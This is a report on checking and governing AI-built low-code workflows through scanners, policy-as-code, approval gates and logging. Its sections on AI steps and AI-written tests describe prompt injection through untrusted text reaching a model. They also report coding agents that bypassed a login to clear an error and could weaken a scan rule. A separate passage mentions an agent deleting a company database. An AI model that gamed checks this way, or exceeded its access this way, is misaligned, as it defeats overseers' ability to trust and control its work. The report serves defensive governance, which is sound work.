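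APSIS found half of the bugs using only its structural rules, and another 46 with the behavioural labels added. Only a quarter of the bugs reported in the survey were structural, so half is more than expected. The benchmark may contain a different mix of bugs, and the researchers counted a bug as found whichever rule flagged it.

The rules and the benchmark also come from the same collection of reports, so APSIS may do worse on unfamiliar workflows. The best evidence that it works elsewhere is a trial on more than 40 active open-source projects outside the collection, in which APSIS found 36 previously unreported bugs. Maintainers fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three.

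### Why nearly half the alarms could be false

In the benchmark, where half of the workflows are faulty, a precision of 0.91 means that about nine in ten alarms are real. Few organisations have so many faulty workflows, and the fewer they have, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

Take 1,000 workflows, of which 100 are faulty. With a recall of 0.84, the scanner catches 84 of the faulty ones and misses 16. With a false-positive rate of 0.08, it also raises an alarm on 72 of the 900 sound ones. That makes 156 alarms, of which 84, or about 54%, are real. In general, if p is the share of workflows that are faulty,

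precision = 0.84p / (0.84p + 0.08(1 − p))

| Faulty workflows in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 420 | 80 | 40 | 91% |
| 100 | 84 | 16 | 72 | 54% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 78 | 18% |

The scanner is equally good in every row. Only the workflows differ.

The real false-positive rate on a company platform could be higher or lower than 0.08. The sound workflows in the benchmark were repaired versions of faulty ones, so they may trigger more false positives than ordinary workflows. But a scanner might also wrongly flag tables and custom steps that are specific to the company.

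The scan is worth running even though only 54% of the workflows it flags are faulty. One workflow in ten is faulty before the scan, compared with 16 of the 844 that pass it, or about one in 53. A specialist who reviews only the 156 flagged workflows will see 84 of the 100 faulty ones. At GPT-5.5's benchmark rates, the specialist would have to review 566 to see 80. These figures cover only the faults that the scanner has rules for.

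### Nine scanners on the same workflows

Professional programmers have used workflow scanners for longer, especially on GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and releases software. Its workflows resemble those on low-code platforms in that an event starts them, they use ready-made components, and someone has to set their permissions.

Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, ran nine free scanners on 2,722 workflows belonging to large technology companies. The results differed widely. For example, two general scanners, poutine and zizmor, reported 47 and 2,296 cases of excessive permissions, respectively. Poutine checks permissions only in situations it classes as dangerous, such as when outsiders can start the workflow, while zizmor flags any permission that appears broader than necessary.

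To see which scanners were right, the researchers labelled 54 of the workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses. Most were "unpinned" components, which the workflow reuses from somebody else without fixing the exact version. If the component's owner or an attacker changes it, the workflow will run the new version without anyone at the company approving it.

| Scanner | Weaknesses compared | Precision | Recall |
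|---|---|---|---|
| poutine | Seven general kinds | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| zizmor | The same seven kinds | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| scharf | Unpinned components | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| scorecard | Unpinned components | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| zizmor | Unpinned components | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| ggshield | Exposed secrets | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Some of these figures rest on very few cases. For example, the sample contained only four exposed secrets, and ggshield found one of them. The scanner versions date from the first half of 2025, and their rules may have improved since.

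The contrast between the two general scanners and scharf is probably more durable. A scanner can usually detect from the file whether a component has a fixed version. Whether a permission is excessive depends on what the job requires, and the file may not contain that information. Similarly, a scanner on a low-code platform should be able to reliably find every workflow that runs as the system user, but it would have much more trouble determining which of them need to.

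Fares and colleagues recommend running poutine with actionlint, which mainly checks that GitHub can run the workflow properly, and rejecting any change that either tool flags. They chose poutine partly because it raises relatively few alarms. But it missed 89% of the weaknesses in the sample that it was supposed to cover, so passing both checks is weak evidence that a workflow is safe. They also suggest adding more specialised scanners. Eight of the nine scanners took about a second or less per workflow, so speed is rarely an obstacle.

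### When a workflow contains an AI step

Most of these scanners follow data through ordinary steps. When a workflow sends text to a language model and then acts on the answer, the text may influence the action even though no step copies the text into it.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents TaintAWI, a scanner built for this case. It treats a model's answer as untrusted whenever untrusted text has reached the model's instructions, then traces the answer to any step that changes something. Finally, it checks for guards, such as a rule that only approved users can start the workflow. An instruction telling the model to ignore manipulation doesn't count as a guard, because the model reads it alongside the text that might manipulate it.

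The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows that use AI components. It raised 519 alarms, and a manual review confirmed 496 as exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Of those 496, 343 had not been reported before. The team prioritised projects that seemed to be in use. At the time of writing, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

Four other scanners raised between 831 and 2,079 alarms each, and none found more than 78 of the 496. This comparison favours TaintAWI, because all 496 came from its own alarms. To look for cases it had missed, the researchers examined 400 alarms that only the other scanners had raised. Of these, 13 were real vulnerabilities of this kind, or about one in 31.

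TaintAWI raised far fewer false alarms because it checked for guards. Without that check, it would have raised 881 alarms for the same 496 vulnerabilities. A scanner for company platforms would likewise need to check who can start each automation as well as what it does.

The version of the incident workflow in which a model picks the best-placed colleague has the structure TaintAWI looks for. A scanner could detect this structure from the stored definition if someone had specified which steps call a model. Wang and colleagues name missing descriptions of new AI components as one of TaintAWI's main limits. The tool can also fail to track data inside complicated scripts.

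### What the platforms' own scanners do

ServiceNow's scanner, Instance Scan, runs rules called checks against tables, records and the platform's settings, according to the company's *Exploring Instance Scan*. The checks look for problems with security, performance and future upgrades, among other things. A user with the right role can scan the whole installation, one application, one update set or a single record, such as a business rule.

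Customers can write their own checks, which most of the research tools don't allow. An administrator could write one that flags any lookup in the Incident table that doesn't filter on whether the incident is open. This check would catch the fault in the inactive-user workflow, but it would also flag a monthly report that is meant to count every incident.

When Instance Scan checks an update set, it examines the current version of each record, not the version in the set, so it misses problems that exist only there. If an administrator corrects the overbroad lookup by hand but deploys only the agent's uncorrected update set, the scan will find nothing wrong.

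Whether Instance Scan's findings stop a release depends on how the company has set up its deployments. In ServiceNow's *Pipelines and Deployments workflow version 24.1.2*, the platform runs the scan and the automated tests on a test copy and attaches the results to the deployment request. According to *Manage deployment requests*, an administrator can then read the results before approving or rejecting the request. A busy administrator could presumably approve it without reading them.

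A separate ServiceNow product, Scan Engine, can enforce the result. It intercepts requests to deploy custom applications and checks them before they can advance, according to ServiceNow's *Deployment and synchronization integrations*. The company using it has to turn this on, and ServiceNow's *Configure AES/AEMC integration properties* adds that deployment pipelines must already exist. The administrator decides what counts as a pass. The check would miss a workflow that somebody builds and activates directly in production, because that involves no deployment request.

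Microsoft's solution checker inspects solutions, the packages in which Power Platform customers move apps and workflows from one environment to another. It applies rules to custom code, formulas and workflow definitions. By 2025, administrators of what Microsoft calls managed environments could set it to warn about solutions with critical problems or block their import. As on ServiceNow, a workflow built directly in the production environment doesn't go through this import check.

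Salesforce's Code Analyzer scans flow definitions and code in Apex and other languages. It is a developer tool and doesn't block anything on its own. A team can set its release process to stop when Code Analyzer finds a problem above a chosen severity, but an employee can activate a flow in Flow Builder without running Code Analyzer.

### Waivers and ignored alarms

A scan that blocks releases needs some way to let through sound automations that it flags by mistake. Without one, 72 sound workflows would be blocked in the example of 1,000. A specialist who spent 20 minutes on each of the 156 alarms would need 52 hours, 24 of them for workflows with nothing wrong.

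Adobe's *Cloud Manager code scan failures and override behavior issues* explains that in its system for releasing websites, critical findings always stop a deployment and nobody can override them. Important findings pause the deployment, and some configurations let a person override them. This is a sensible model for low-code platforms if the rules for critical findings rarely raise false alarms. A rule against passwords in scripts might meet that condition, but a rule against excessive permissions probably wouldn't.

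The person who asked for the automation shouldn't grant the waiver, because they want the automation released and often can't judge the finding. A waiver should apply only to the version the specialist examined, so that it can't hide an alarm about a later change.

False alarms also make people less careful with real ones. An administrator who has dismissed 30 alarms in a row will probably give the next one less attention, so the required scan still runs but its findings are not properly reviewed. To guard against this, a company can run each new rule for a few weeks without blocking anything and count how many of its alarms are real. It can then make the reliable rules compulsory and send the findings of the others to a specialist.

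A scan that never finishes produces no findings to waive. ServiceNow's *AES/AEMC integration properties* tells administrators to set a time limit for scans, and Scan Engine rejects any application whose scan exceeds it. Rejection is safer because an application too large to scan would otherwise go live unchecked.

Static analysis misses some dangers because they don't appear in the workflow's definition. A scanner can detect that a workflow uses a stored token, but usually not how much the token permits, which is what mattered when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. It can also list the workflow's connectors, but a company needs separate rules about which connections to allow.

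### Tests and rules written by the same AI

Scans and tests often run together before a release, and an AI can now write both. ServiceNow's *Example Build Agent use cases* suggests having Build Agent write tests for the untested parts of an application and Instance Scan checks that enforce a company's own standards. One agent could therefore write an automation, its tests and the rules it has to pass.

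Tests written from a finished automation tend to record what the automation does instead of what it should do. Asked to test the inactive-user workflow, the agent might create a closed incident, see the workflow reassign it, and write a test that expects this. The test would pass until somebody added the missing filter, then fail, making the correction look like the error. Such tests still help catch unplanned changes, but a person who knows the job has to decide what result to expect.

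AI-written scan rules are a better option. A company needs far fewer rules than automations, so a specialist can read each one, and a good rule applies to every automation the company builds afterwards. But the agent can also get a rule wrong. For example, if its rule for Incident table lookups accepts any condition on the incident's state, a workflow that collects only closed incidents would pass when it should fail.

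Chen and colleagues' benchmark suggests a way to catch this. For each rule, a specialist can keep a faulty workflow and a corrected copy, and confirm that the rule flags only the faulty one. ServiceNow already lets users test a single check by itself. The specialist should choose the examples, because an agent that has misunderstood the rule is likely to choose examples that fit the misunderstanding.

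The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the tests and rules that apply to its own work. An agent that has to clear a failed scan can either fix the automation or weaken the rule, and weakening the rule may be easier. Coding agents have done something similar in web applications, where they removed a login error by adding a way to bypass the login.

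## How does policy-as-code keep an automation within set limits?

Policy-as-code keeps an organisation's rules in a system separate from the automations they govern, so an agent that can't edit that system can't weaken the rules. The rules can also cover things that aren't faults. For example, a company may want to forbid a workflow that emails new employees' details to an outside insurer, even if the workflow works perfectly.

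Policies are dependable when the platform can determine the relevant facts, such as which connectors a workflow uses, but much less so when the limit depends on what the data means or where it ends up. The studies below measured how people use policy-as-code and how well AI writes it, but not whether it prevents incidents.

### Facts, rules, decisions and enforcement

A policy system starts with facts about the automation, such as the tables it reads, the connectors it uses and its run-as identity. It applies a rule to those facts to reach a decision, usually to allow the automation, deny it or send it to a person for approval. The platform then acts on the decision at the enforcement point, for example by refusing to save a workflow.

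The software that evaluates the rules, called a policy engine, is often separate from the software that enforces them. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose open-source engine, only returns a decision. If a platform deploys the workflow regardless of that decision, the policy has no effect.

### One policy and three workflows

Suppose a company decides that no automation may send personnel records outside, and that a person must approve any automation that can delete records. In pseudocode, the policy is:

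```
if the workflow reads personnel records
   and sends data outside the company:
       DENY
else if the workflow can delete records:
       REQUIRE APPROVAL
else:
       ALLOW
```

The engine needs three facts about each workflow.

| Workflow | Reads personnel records | Sends data outside | Can delete records | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails new employees' details to an insurer | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
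| Deletes incidents closed more than five years ago | No | No | Yes | Require approval |
| Reassigns a departed employee's incidents | No | No | No | Allow |

The insurer workflow meets both conditions of the first rule, so the engine denies it without checking any later rules. The clean-up workflow doesn't meet the first rule but does meet the second, so it waits for a named person. The inactive-user workflow meets neither rule, so the engine allows it.

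The order of the rules matters. If the insurer workflow also deleted records, the engine would deny it because the rule against deleting records comes first. If the approval rule came first, the engine would send the workflow to an approver, who might allow it.

"Allow" means only that the workflow stays within these limits. The inactive-user workflow would still reassign closed incidents and could still pass a confidential complaint to a manager. Its first "No" is also a judgement, because the workflow reads the User table, which holds employees' names and managers, and someone at the company has to decide whether that table counts as personnel records.

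### How Open Policy Agent evaluates a rule

Open Policy Agent uses rules written in a language called Rego. Software requesting a decision sends the engine structured data, called the input. The engine evaluates the input against its rules and any background data it holds. For the insurer workflow, the input could be the workflow's stored definition, and the background data could be the company's list of tables that contain personnel records.

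In Rego, a rule applies only if all its conditions hold. When several rules share a name, only one of them needs to apply. The engine's documentation gives an example policy for five servers that forbids the insecure protocol http on any server reachable from the internet and telnet on all servers. To find the servers reachable from the internet, the engine looks up each server's ports and the network each port is on, then checks whether that network is public. Two servers are reachable from the internet, and one of them uses http. A third server, on a private network, uses telnet. The engine returns a list of these two violations, which other software can show to the user.

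When a rule refers to a missing fact, the result is "undefined", which is different from false. If the list of networks were missing from the input, the engine would find no public servers and would not report the http violation. The documentation's policy denies by default but allows anything with no violations, so a missing fact could make it allow something it should deny.

The worked policy has the same weakness. If the platform can't tell whether a workflow sends data outside, the first rule doesn't apply and the workflow may end up allowed. An extra rule straight after the denial rule would fix this by requiring approval whenever any of the three facts is unknown.

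### Editing, deployment and run time

A platform can enforce the same rule at several moments, and it has different facts at each.

| Enforcement point | What the platform can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | The connectors and steps in the draft | Some values, such as a recipient's address, may not exist yet |
| Deployment | The finished package and where it is going | Misses anything built directly in production |
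| Run time | The actual record, recipient and user | A denial halfway through can leave a job half done |

Enforcing limits during editing is easiest on the builder, who learns about a limit before finishing the work. Microsoft's *Data policies* gives the example of a company that blocks a weather connector. A builder who adds the connector to a workflow can't save the workflow and gets an error message explaining why.

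Run-time enforcement is necessary because policies change after workflows go live. When an administrator changes a policy in Power Platform, the change reaches each environment, a separate space that holds its own apps, workflows and data. The environment's apps and workflows periodically check for updates. The platform then re-evaluates each one, suspends those that violate the new policy and disables connections that use a blocked connector. Anything already running fails when it tries to use a blocked connector. Microsoft says this process takes under an hour in most cases and 24 hours in the most extreme, so a policy change is too slow to stop a leak in progress.

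### Connector groups in Power Platform

Power Platform's data policies, also called data loss prevention (DLP) policies, mainly control connectors. According to Microsoft's *Connector classification*, an administrator puts each connector in the Business, Non-Business or Blocked group. No app or workflow may use a blocked connector, and none may combine a Business connector with a Non-Business one. If SharePoint and Salesforce are Business and Gmail is Non-Business, a workflow can copy a file from Salesforce to SharePoint but can't send it through Gmail.

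The Business and Non-Business groups serve only to separate connectors, and Microsoft points out that the names have no meaning of their own. A new policy puts every connector in Non-Business, so it separates nothing until an administrator moves some of them. A new customer has no data policies, so every builder can use every connector.

Advice differs on how to treat connectors that Microsoft adds. Microsoft advises putting them in Non-Business until somebody has evaluated them. Devaney's *8 Power Platform DLP Policy Best Practices* recommends blocking them, and so does Britain's National Health Service, whose *DLP Policy* makes users request an exception. Blocking seems better for an organisation with many citizen developers, provided somebody answers the requests quickly. Putting new connectors in Non-Business is adequate only if every sensitive system is already in the Business group.

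These policies cannot block some connectors, including Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and Dataverse (Power Platform's own database). For connectors that an administrator can block, the policy can also allow some actions and forbid others, such as allowing reading but not modifying. A policy could therefore forbid deletion in many outside systems, but not in Dataverse.

Microsoft's *Advanced connector policies (preview)* describes a stricter replacement, which permits only the connectors and actions on a single list. In managed environments, it can block even Outlook and Dataverse. It drops the Business and Non-Business groups because the distinction "wasn't deemed effective in policy management". SAPinsider's *Microsoft Power Platform Tightens SAP Governance With Advanced Connector Policies* reports that the feature became generally available on 4 June 2026. But according to a later update in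 a Microsoft notice republished on itelio's website, the feature has been disabled and a new date will follow. Administrators should check whether they have it before relying on it.

### Environments and pipelines

Data policies apply to environments, not to individual users. Microsoft's *Introduction* to deployment pipelines recommends at least four environments, for development, testing, production and the pipeline itself. Microsoft suggests a restrictive policy for every environment except selected ones, so that it automatically covers new ones. Production environments then get policies suited to their work.

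A data policy doesn't fully separate development from production, because it doesn't distinguish connectors to test systems from connectors to live ones. A citizen developer in the development environment could connect a half-finished workflow to the production database. Only the permissions on the connection itself would prevent that.

A pipeline moves a finished package from one environment to the next. Microsoft's *Extend pipelines in Power Platform* describes three points at which a company can make the process stop and wait:

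1. After the builder requests deployment, but before the package leaves the development environment, the company can run its own checks.
2. A person can approve the deployment, which then runs under a service identity or the pipeline owner's identity instead of the builder's.
3. After that approval, the company can insert a last check or a final approval.

The second step lets builders request deployments without access to production. The pipeline also stores the exported package, prevents anyone from altering it and sends the same version through every later stage, so production receives what the approver saw.

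The worked policy could run at the first step. An automatic check would extract the three facts from the package and send them to a policy engine. The check would then reject the insurer workflow, send the clean-up workflow to an approver and let the inactive-user workflow continue. Data policies alone couldn't do this because they have no "send for approval" decision. Companies must also ensure that builders use the official pipeline, because the personal pipelines builders can create don't support these extra steps.

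### Connectors that are too general to classify

A connector group covers a whole system, whereas the worked policy covers particular data and recipients. Suppose the personnel records are in Dataverse and the insurer workflow sends them through Outlook. A company will almost certainly put both connectors in the Business group, because ordinary work needs them together. The data policy would then allow the workflow, even though Outlook can send email to anyone.

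The HTTP connector is broader still, since it can send data to any web address. Administrators can restrict the addresses for HTTP and five other connectors, but Microsoft notes that the restriction applies only when the builder has typed in a fixed address, not when the workflow assembles the address while running. A company can close this gap by blocking HTTP in ordinary environments and allowing it in one environment limited to a short list of builders.

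The facts the engine relies on can also be wrong. If nobody has labelled a new table of disciplinary records as personnel data, the engine will apply the rules correctly and still allow the export. The workflow's stored definition is a better source of facts than the requester or the AI that wrote it, but even with static analysis it may not reveal everything a script step can do. Treating any workflow with an unexamined script as "unknown" would send it to a person.

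### Permitted workflows that leak when chained

Two workflows can each pass a policy against sending personnel records outside the organization, yet together send those records out. For example, one workflow copies new employees' details from personnel records into a shared spreadsheet, and another, built months earlier by somebody else, sends new rows of that spreadsheet to a supplier. The policy engine allows the first because it sends nothing outside, and the second because it reads only a spreadsheet.

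Researchers first studied this problem in consumer services. If This Then That, or IFTTT, lets people link devices and online accounts with simple rules, such as posting every new photo to a website. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) labelled each trigger and action by who could learn of it and who could cause it. It counted a secrecy violation when information went from a more private source to a more public destination, and an integrity violation when an untrusted source controlled a trusted action, as when strangers voting on a photo site change the wallpaper on somebody's phone.

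About half of the 19,323 published rules had at least one potential violation. The researchers estimated that for a user with 30 rules, at least two on average would form a chain, in which one rule's action sets off another. More than half of these chains contained a potentially unsafe rule, and the service did not show users that the chains existed.

Later work made the danger look smaller. *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed. Automatic analysis flagged about 57% of them, but after considering how people used the rules, the researchers concluded that just over 3% could lead to harm through lost secrecy and that 8.6% posed serious integrity risks. *If This Context Then That Concern*, a survey of 386 people, found that their view of a rule's risk changed with circumstances such as where a device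 was and who could observe the result.

These were mostly household automations and the 2020 sample was small, so the percentages are weak evidence about companies. Still, the gap between flagged and harmful rules is a warning that an analysis following only broad labels will block a lot of harmless work.

The review *Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems* (2019) describes two remedies for one kind of information leak in IFTTT. "Breaking the flow" lets each automation use either private or public services, but not both, which also blocks harmless automations. "Tracking the flow" follows the information and stops only the leaks.

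Microsoft's connector groups are a form of breaking the flow, and under the documented rules they block chains of workflows better than the worked policy does. If SharePoint is Business and Gmail is Non-Business, adding more workflows doesn't get data from one to the other, because every workflow in the chain has to stay within one group. The data can still get across through an environment that groups the connectors differently, or through a custom connector, which by default works with either group. It can also leave without a chain, through a Business connector such as Outlook.

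Tracking would suit the example policy. When the first workflow writes to the spreadsheet, the platform would label the spreadsheet as containing personnel data. The second workflow would then count as reading personnel records, and the engine would deny it. Nobody would have changed this older workflow, so the platform would have to re-evaluate it when the label is applied. Labels also tend to spread. A report that contains only the number of new employees would inherit the label, so somebody needs the authority to remove it.

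### Conflicting rules and permanent exceptions

When rules conflict, the safest convention is to let a denial override any permission. Cedar, a policy language created at Amazon, permits a request only if at least one rule allows it and none forbids it. Power Platform likewise applies the most restrictive combination of all the policies on an environment.

This convention is safe but can produce unintended results. In an example from Microsoft, three policies each divide the same ten connectors into two groups. Two connectors can work together only if all three policies put them in the same group, so there are eight (2³) possible combined groups. Outlook ends up alone in one of them, although each policy by itself would let it work with four other connectors. Microsoft recommends having as few policies per environment as possible.

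People who run into such a block will ask for an exception. Microsoft's guidance gives administrators three options: refuse the request, add the connector to the default policy, or exclude the environment from that policy and write a special one for it. Adding the connector to the default policy grants the exception to everyone. Microsoft doesn't mention an end date for any of these options, so an exception made for a two-week project could stay in place for years after the project ends.

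A general policy engine can handle exceptions as data. Each exception would list the workflow, its version, the person who approved it and an end date, and the rule would compare that end date with today's date. If the company let the insurer workflow run until 31 March, the engine would deny it again on 1 April. The owner needs a warning well before then, because a sudden stop could leave new employees without insurance.

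### Testing a policy before it takes effect

A mistake in a policy affects every automation the policy covers. One wrong connector classification could suspend hundreds of live workflows within an hour, so organisations that use policy-as-code usually keep the rules in version control, as programmers do with code.

Each policy test pairs sample facts with the expected decision. The three workflows in the worked example would make good first tests, and each becomes more useful alongside a near-copy that differs in one fact. For instance, the policy should allow the insurer workflow if it sends the details to an internal address. As with a new scan rule, a company can first run a new policy version without enforcing it to see which existing workflows it would stop.

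With three yes-or-no facts, a test can cover all eight combinations. The policy should deny two, require approval for three and allow three. If each fact can also be unknown, there are 27 combinations, and the version with the extra rule should deny three, allow three and send 21 for approval. A policy with 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million combinations, too many to write out by hand. Cedar has a tool that converts policies into logical formulas and can compare two policies over every possible request. If the policies differ, the tool produces a request for which they give different results.

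### When AI drafts the policy

An administrator can now describe a policy in plain language and have AI write the code. The resulting policy usually passes the policy language's own checks but often produces some wrong decisions.

In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write access policies for 228 open-source projects from the projects' code, comments and documentation. After automatic repair, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid. The researchers then had different models write test requests with expected decisions. Policies in the language Rego gave the expected decision only 76% to 80% of the time. Human reviewers judged 91.5% of a sample of the Rego tests correct, so faulty tests probably explain less than half of the disagreements. Agreement was 98% or more in another language, where most decisions depended on at most one condition.

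Between 41% and 56% of the policies that the projects' own developers wrote failed the same validity checks, but failing doesn't necessarily mean a policy made wrong decisions. In one project, four files failed only because a small configuration file was missing, and adding it made them valid.

Interpreting the request is the harder problem. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who wants band members to be able to download an album. A policy that gives access to anyone with the role "band member" looks right, but it also admits the members of every other band. The worked policy is similarly ambiguous, because "outside the company" might or might not include a subsidiary or a contractor with a company email address.

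AutoCedar breaks the requirements into small statements, and a person or another model approves each one, shown beside the sentence it came from. The system uses the approved statements to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must never allow. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's tools check it against those limits. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, this method produced an equivalent policy in 89%, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. In another test with 316 access requests, AutoCedar decided 268 correctly, while direct generation decided 109 correctly.

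Simpler checks can catch specific errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes one that looks for phrases such as "their own records" in the original request and checks that the generated rule contains a matching ownership condition. This check runs as ordinary code and does not rely on the model. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a similar fixed check to reject contradictory policies that no request could satisfy.

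Automatically written tests offer less protection. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) generates a rule and its tests from the same breakdown of the request, so a mistake in the breakdown can appear in both. The same problem can occur when one agent writes an automation and its tests. The administrator should therefore write at least a few of the tests' expected decisions, starting with those for the workflows the company most wants to stop.

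### Do such policies reduce incidents?

*An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) examined 399 projects that use policy-as-code. About 65% of the policies the researchers classified were mainly for security, and another 21% were mainly for compliance. But 37% of the projects were documentation, tutorials or demonstrations, so a policy file often doesn't mean that a live system enforces it. The researchers measured adoption and purpose but didn't compare incidents before and after adoption.

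Microsoft's guidance and the studies of AI-written policies don't report such a comparison either. The case for policy-as-code therefore rests on how it works. Blocking a connector reliably prevents workflows from using it, however the AI wrote them. How many leaks that prevents depends on how many would have gone through that connector and whether employees find another route. A large company could measure this by introducing a policy in some departments a few months before others and comparing their incidents, as long as it also counted leaks through unapproved tools.

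## How is an automation watched, stopped and retired once it is running?

A policy can stop an automation from using a blocked connector, but a permitted automation can still do the wrong thing thousands of times. Somebody then has to notice the problem, stop the automation and repair the damage.

Low-code platforms supply most of the tools for watching, stopping and retiring automations, but their defaults leave large gaps. ServiceNow doesn't keep a detailed record of what a workflow did unless an administrator has turned that setting on, and its standard rollback feature doesn't appear to cover ordinary workflows. Human approval before an action also seems rare. In the largest study of public workflows that use a language model, fewer than 3% had a detectable approval step.

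### Human approval in 6,003 public workflows

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 templates from n8n's public library, all containing a language model. A template's stored definition lists its steps and connections, so they could trace the model's output without running the template. From each model step, they followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for an action that could affect an outside service, such as sending an email or writing to a database.

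| What lies between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval on at least one path | 167 | 2.78 |
| Workflow logic on at least one path, but no human approval | 2,509 | 41.80 |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52 |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71 |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20 |

"Workflow logic" includes both conditions that block bad output and steps that reformat the model's answer, so the 41.80% is not the share of workflows that check the answer. The 26.52% can include harmless actions, such as posting a summary to the builder's own Slack channel.

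The 2.78% figure could be too high, because a workflow counted if it had one approval on one path, even if its other paths had none. It could also be too low, because only clear signs of approval counted, so a workflow that saves a draft for a person to read before sending it would be missed.

The study also found that 1,829 workflows used at least one of n8n's error-handling features. Tracing back from those features led to a model's output in only 684 workflows, or 11% of all those studied. The most common features let the workflow continue after an error or retry the failed step, which doesn't help when a model returns a wrong answer in a valid format.

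Public templates are often tutorials or demonstrations, and companies may add approvals when they adapt them. The templates may also have been built by hand, so the figures are not evidence about what AI builders produce. A definition shows only an automation's design, which can include an approval step that people click through without reading or an error branch that never runs.

### Approve, reject, time out, escalate

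Tang and colleagues illustrate a sound approval gate with a publishing template that Sarvia created for *Production AI Playbook*, an n8n series. Someone submits a text through a form, and a model improves it. The workflow sends the result to a reviewer on Slack or by email, with buttons to approve or reject, and pauses. It publishes the text if the reviewer approves, sends it to a separate branch if the reviewer rejects it, and emails a manager if nobody answers in time.

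When a manager is asked to approve a text, a missing reply is the easiest outcome to handle wrongly. n8n's *Production AI Playbook* explains that when the time limit passes, the workflow resumes with no approval data, so it must first check whether an answer exists. A workflow that checks only for a rejection would treat a missing reply as approval and publish the text. The text should also stay unpublished while the manager decides.

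ServiceNow creates approval requests for inactive users by default, according to its *Workflow Studio flow system properties*, so a request may go to a reviewer who has left the organization. Without a time limit, that request could wait indefinitely.

n8n recommends showing the reviewer the original input as well as the AI's output, and logging who decided, when, and what they saw. It also suggests replacing approvals with spot checks once a reviewer approves 99% of the outputs. That is reasonable if the outputs are good, but a reviewer who has stopped reading would also approve 99%. A company could find out by including a few deliberately faulty items before it relaxes the gate.

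Some automations require human review only for doubtful cases. In an invoice template that Tang and colleagues describe, a model extracts the amounts, ordinary code repairs the format and looks for duplicates, and only the ambiguous invoices go to a person. This saves time, but the code may miss a wrong amount that is plausible.

The inactive-user workflow could use a similar gate, reassigning up to 50 incidents by itself and asking a person before reassigning more. Atlassian's *Email or Slack a list of work items assigned to deactivated users* describes an even more cautious design, a scheduled rule that sends administrators the list and leaves the reassignment to them.

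### Finding the automation behind 5,000 wrong changes

Suppose the inactive-user workflow went live without such a gate and still collects closed incidents. The company closes a support office, and a personnel clerk deactivates ten accounts in one afternoon. Each departed employee had 500 closed incidents, so the workflow runs ten times and reassigns 5,000 of them to managers. The next morning, a manager asks why the old incidents were reassigned.

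An administrator first has to identify the automation responsible, which requires an inventory. In *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding*, Zeltser recommends recording what data each tool uses, where it runs, what permissions it has, who built and owns it, and when it was last updated. The administrator could then search the inventory for every tool that can edit the Incident table.

Some platforms compile much of this automatically. Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory* covers the apps, workflows and agents that employees build on the platform, and new or changed items appear within 15 minutes. A preview feature also lists their connectors. But for workflows, the owner column shows the creator even after ownership changes, so a company that relies on it could contact someone who no longer owns the workflow.

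The named owner should be able to decide whether closed incidents should move and have the authority to switch the workflow off. The original requester may be suitable, but needs a deputy to cover holidays.

### Logs that identify the real actor

If the workflow runs as the user who started it, the incidents' history will show the name of the clerk, who only deactivated some accounts and may never have heard of the workflow. If it runs as the system user, the history will show only "system". A reply in *Run as System property in Flow designer*, a discussion on ServiceNow's community forum, describes this as a headache when auditors want to know who made a change.

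According to ServiceNow, a workflow's execution details show which user ran it and with which added roles. But the platform doesn't generate these details for live runs by default, and if they were off during a run, nobody can recover them later. Tests always generate full details, so a builder who saw them during testing may assume that live runs have them too.

Even when an administrator turns on the basic logging level, it mainly records whether each step ran and how long it took. The next level also records the values each step used, but ServiceNow describes it as for debugging only. It is therefore safer for a workflow that changes many records to write its own log. Each entry should contain the workflow's version, the person whose action started it, the run-as identity, the incident, and the old and new assignees. The old assignee is the most useful item because it is needed to reverse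 a wrong assignment.

### Limits and alerts

ServiceNow's default limits would not have prevented the mistake. A lookup returns at most 1,000 records, but each of the ten runs needed far fewer. The platform stops certain loops after 1,000 rounds, but not loops that go through a list of records. It also stops workflows that run for more than an hour.

The lookup limit can also cause errors, because the platform ignores any records above it. If an employee leaves 1,400 matching incidents, the workflow will miss 400 of them and may still appear to have finished.

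Power Automate's daily allowance is also too high to catch this fault. Microsoft's *Power Automate licensing FAQ* explains that the trigger and every action count towards it, and actions inside a loop count each time the loop repeats. An equivalent workflow would use 503 actions per run: the trigger, the lookup, the loop and 500 updates. Ten runs would use 5,030, about 2% of the 250,000 daily actions that one Process licence allows. Power Automate slows workflows that exceed their limits and, according to Microsoft's *Understand platform limits and avoid throttling*, turns them off only after 14 days of continuous throttling.

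These limits mainly protect the service from overload. To protect the company's records, the workflow should count the incidents before changing any of them and stop if there are too many. It also needs a daily limit across all runs, since ten runs of 45 incidents would each stay under a limit of 50 but together change 450. A spending cap is more useful for workflows that call a model or another paid service.

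Microsoft lets administrators track the success rate of their workflows, but all ten of these runs would count as successes. Its workflow reports also refresh only about once every 24 hours, according to Microsoft's guidance. An alert would be more useful if it compared the number of incidents the workflow changes in an hour with its normal number, and notified the owner immediately when the number jumped.

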